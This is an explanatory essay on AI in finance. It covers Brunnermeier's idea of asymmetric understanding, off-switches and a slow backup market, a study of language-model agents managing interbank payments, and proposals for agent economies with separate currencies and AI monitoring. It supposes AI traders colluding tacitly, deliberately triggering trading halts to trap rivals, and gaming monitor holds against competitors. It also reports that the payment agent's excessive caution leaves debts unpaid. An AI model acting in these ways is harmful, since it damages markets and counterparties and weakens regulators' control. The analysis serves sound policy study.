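In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, written for the August 2026 meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, the Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026) describes a problem he calls asymmetric understanding. One side can reliably predict how the other will respond, while the other has no adequate picture of the first and keeps misreading it. This is a worse problem than asymmetric information, where one side simply knows more than the other. Someone selling a used car knows more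 about its gearbox than the buyer does, but both know what a broken gearbox is, and inspections and warranties deal with the difference reasonably well.

His main illustration is the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. In finance, AI systems can learn how people behave from an enormous written record, including every speech a central banker has given, but people have no comparable way to read an AI system's decision rules.

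A program that merely behaves erratically doesn't meet Brunnermeier's definition, because it understands nothing. Nor do two AI traders that baffle each other.

If AI traders had this advantage, prices would become less useful. A baker who sees the price of wheat jump can usually guess that somebody expects a poor harvest. If the buyers were AI systems whose reasons nobody could reconstruct, the baker would learn very little. Traders who normally buy when prices fall would also hold back, since they couldn't tell whether the fall was a mistake. In 2010, a shortage of such buyers turned a large sale into a crash.

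AI traders might also learn to keep prices at levels that benefit them without communicating. Brunnermeier cites research in which simple learning programs coordinated more than language models did, so the danger depends on the kind of AI. He suggests batch auctions for this problem too, because they make it harder for cartel members to see which of them has stopped cooperating.

### Why halts and off-switches may disappoint

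Brunnermeier accepts that trading halts have worked against flash crashes, but he worries that clever traders can exploit them. Suppose an exchange stops trading when a share has fallen 10%. Once it is down 9%, everybody who wants to sell has a reason to hurry, and their selling pushes it down to 10%. An AI trader could deliberately cause that last 1% drop to trap a rival that still needed to sell, and have its own orders ready for when trading reopens.

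An off-switch for AI trading could cause further damage. Suppose a regulator turns off a firm's software after it has bought $10 million of shares but before it can sell $10 million of futures to hedge them. If the market then falls 3%, the firm loses $300,000 on an unhedged position it never meant to hold. Other firms would be caught the same way at the same time, and many of the usual buyers would be gone because algorithms do most of the market making. Regulators might therefore be afraid to use the switch.

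Requiring a person to approve large trades has a similar weakness. If the approver can't understand the trade either, the requirement makes someone legally responsible without giving anyone more control.

Brunnermeier extends the argument to central banks, which have spent decades becoming more predictable. AI traders could use that predictability to build positions so fragile that the bank would have to rescue them. He would prefer blunt, strict rules and would want any uncertainty to come from real randomness within announced limits, because AI systems would soon work out a merely vague policy.

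This scenario is extreme, and Brunnermeier calls his policy ideas speculative. He presents no evidence that AI traders already understand markets better than people collectively do. His own example shows that the gap in understanding can close, because Go professionals later worked out why the move was good. He writes of AI's benefits for finance: "On balance these advantages likely outweigh the downside risks."

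### A slower market in reserve

Brunnermeier's main proposal is to divide financial markets into a fast one dominated by AI and a slow one with simple orders and no AI traders. If the fast market failed, people could still trade in the slow one, and a regulator could temporarily let essential business move there. That would make an off-switch more believable, because turning off the fast market would no longer stop all trading.

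The slow market has to operate every day, because people who never trade lose the skill. Brunnermeier compares it to cash. When card payments failed during the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, only cash worked, and it helped because people still had some and shops still accepted it.

Dividing a market leaves fewer buyers and sellers in each half, so even in good times a pension fund selling a large block of shares would probably get less for it. Brunnermeier accepts this drawback as necessary to contain a crisis.

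In the flash crash, arbitrageurs took only minutes to carry the selling from futures into shares, even though these were already separate markets. This suggests that if anyone may trade in both the fast market and the slow one, falling prices in the fast market will pull down prices in the slow one. A ban on trading in both would stop most of this, but it would be hard to enforce, because a person who types in whatever an AI system recommends looks like any other human trader.

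The slow market might also be too small to absorb a large sale. In the 2010 flash crash, intermediaries who could hold 6,000 contracts faced a sale of 75,000. A market designed as a refuge would need buyers with enough capital for sales of that size and a reason to stay during the long periods when the fast market offered better prices.

### AI agents and the cash of banks

Banks could use AI agents to handle large payments to each other, where a failure would spread quickly. Banks send these payments through systems such as Fedwire in the United States, which settle each one individually and immediately. A bank can set aside plenty of cash each morning, which is expensive, or wait for incoming money, which delays its own payments.

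Aldasoro and Desai, economists at the BIS and the Bank of Canada, gave this job to a general-purpose language model in a series of written scenarios. Each scenario listed the bank's cash, its waiting payments, and the likelihood that an urgent payment would come up or that money would arrive.

When cash was tight, the AI system usually delayed small, non-urgent payments in case an urgent one came up. When money was likely to arrive, it sent the less risky payments and held back the rest. When asked how much cash to set aside for the day, it chose a modest amount and relied on later receipts. It also referred suspicious instructions to a person. Its choices stayed sensible in more complicated scenarios but varied somewhat from one run to the next.

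The model remained cautious even when an urgent payment was very unlikely. Aldasoro and Desai see this as a sign that its prudence is robust. It could equally mean that the model gives too little weight to the odds. Excessive caution also harms other banks.

Suppose bank A owes $100 million to B, B owes the same to C, and C owes the same to A. Each has exactly $100 million. If A pays first, B can use that money to pay C, C can pay A, and each bank ends the day with what it started with. If each bank's agent instead keeps the $100 million in case something urgent comes up, none of the debts are paid.

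Aldasoro and Desai tested one agent at a time, so their results don't show how often this would happen. They recommend simulations with many agents before any system-wide use. Until then, they would limit agents to low-risk work, such as non-urgent payments, with people able to overrule them. They also warn about many banks relying on the same model. Brunnermeier proposes that central banks' stress tests also require each bank to show that it could cope if a widely used model failed or its maker suddenly withdrew it.

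### Planned or unplanned, open or closed

Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea of separation to agents' trade in general. They classify an agent economy by whether somebody planned it and by how permeable it is, meaning how easily events inside it affect the human economy and the reverse. The combinations might look like this:

| | Effects pass through easily | Barriers hold most effects back |
|---|---|---|
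| **Planned** | A supervised trial in which agents run a university's real power supply | A market where agents pay in a restricted currency |
| **Unplanned** | Agents spending dollars on the open web | Agents that trade mostly with one another because dealing with people is awkward |

They expect an unplanned and highly permeable economy unless somebody acts, and agents' x402 payments in USDC fit that description.

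A completely sealed economy would be useless, since nothing it produced could reach people, so the practical choice is how much to let through. No single company or government can make that choice for everybody. If one marketplace makes agents use a restricted currency, sellers who prefer dollars can go to another.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose that software monitor the market, because people are too slow to do it. A first layer of AI overseers would flag suspicious payments. A second automated layer would place temporary holds and collect evidence, and only the hardest cases would reach human experts. If a market handled a million payments a day and the first layer flagged one in a thousand, the second layer would receive 1,000 cases. If it settled 95% of them, people would have to review the remaining 50.

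That is a manageable number, but Brunnermeier's worry about trading halts also applies here. An agent that learned what triggers a hold could try to trigger one on its competitors.

### A currency that is hard to cash in

People might want AI agents to use a separate currency as a barrier between agent markets and the human economy, even though agents have little need for one themselves. Suppose 100,000 people each pay $100 into a scheme and get 100 credits for their agents to spend. The operator holds the $10 million and lets each person change at most 5 credits a day back into dollars.

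If a thief with 200 accounts finds a flaw and steals 4 million credits in ten minutes, free conversion would let the thief leave with $4 million before anybody noticed. With a limit of $5 per account per day, the thief gets only $1,000 on the first day, and the operator has time to freeze the accounts and return the credits.

The limit also slows a panic. If everybody wants to withdraw at the same time, the operator pays out $500,000 a day instead of $10 million all at once, which gives it 20 days to find the fault or sell its investments. Nobody can lose more than the $100 they put in, unless they have borrowed against their credits or promised them to somebody else.

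However, the barrier restricts only the flow of money. If people rely on their agents to order medicine through the scheme, a breakdown will leave them without medicine, whatever the rules on conversion.

The limit also restricts honest businesses. A translator who earns 600 credits a month from agents can change only 150 of them into dollars, and she can't pay her rent in credits. She will either charge agents more or stop working for them. The operator could give businesses a higher limit, but then the thief would register as a business to get it.

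The translator does have another way out. She can find somebody who wants credits, transfer 100 to them inside the scheme and receive $80 by bank transfer. If the operator forbids such transfers, the buyer can sell her a worthless file for 100 credits instead. Countries that restrict currency exchange have often had black markets for the same reason. If an outside exchange paid 80 cents per credit and could find enough buyers, the results would be:

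| | Free conversion | Limit of 5 credits a day | Same limit, with an outside exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief, first day | $4 million | $1,000 | About $3.2 million |
| Translator, one month | $600 | $150 | $510 |

In practice, the price would drop long before the thief had sold 4 million credits. But the exchange that saves the translator's business also lets the thief sell credits, and it is difficult to block the thief without also blocking the translator.

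The operator could go further and allow payments only to approved sellers, but then agents could not hire one another freely. Tomašev and colleagues suggest some human oversight of exchanges between agent currencies and ordinary money. They also draw on existing local currencies, whose designers sometimes forbid conversion or allow very little of it. They also propose several agent currencies for different purposes, so that trouble in one is less likely to spread to the rest.

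The barrier works best while the scheme is small. Somebody with $100 in it can wait 20 days to get the money out. But the limit itself would be disastrous for somebody with savings of $20,000 in it, who would need nearly 11 years to withdraw them.

### An equal budget for every agent

A separate currency could also make agents' trade fairer. Tomašev and colleagues adapt the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of dividing resources through an auction in which everyone starts with the same amount to spend. In their version, each user's agent would receive the same number of credits, regardless of the user's wealth, and bid for things from a shared pool, such as computing power, data or a place at the front of a queue.

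Dworkin's test of a fair result is that nobody would prefer somebody else's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 credits each, and the pool contains an evening of computing time and access to a set of data. This is what each item is worth to them, in credits:

| | Computing time | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 30 |
| Ben | 40 | 60 |

In an auction with rising bids, Ana gets the computing time for 41 credits, just above what Ben would pay, and Ben gets the data for 31. The computing time is worth 70 to Ana and she has 59 credits left, for a total of 129. Ben's data and leftover credits would be worth only 30 + 69 = 99 to her. Ben likewise values what he has at 129 and what Ana has at 99, so neither envies the other.

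The result depends on both agents bidding well. If Ben's agent underestimates how much he values the data and stops bidding at 20, Ana's agent buys it for 21 and ends up with both items and 38 credits. Ben has only his 100 credits, and he would value Ana's position at 138. Tomašev and colleagues concede that better agents may bid more effectively, so equal budgets wouldn't remove the bargaining advantage that strong models already have over weak ones. They also point out that the auction doesn't account for people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them.

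Budgets stay equal only if participants can't buy more of the currency with outside money. If Ana can buy 200 extra credits on an outside exchange for $160, she starts with 300 credits to Ben's 100, and the auction again favours whoever has more dollars. The operator also has to stop anyone from collecting several budgets under different names. Tomašev and colleagues suggest proof of personhood for this, which has drawbacks for people who can't or won't provide it.

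The proposals give less detail about who would supply computing to the pool. Private companies own most of the world's AI computing and can sell it for dollars, so they have little reason to auction it for credits that are hard to convert. The pool would probably contain only computing that a government, a university or a charity had already paid for.
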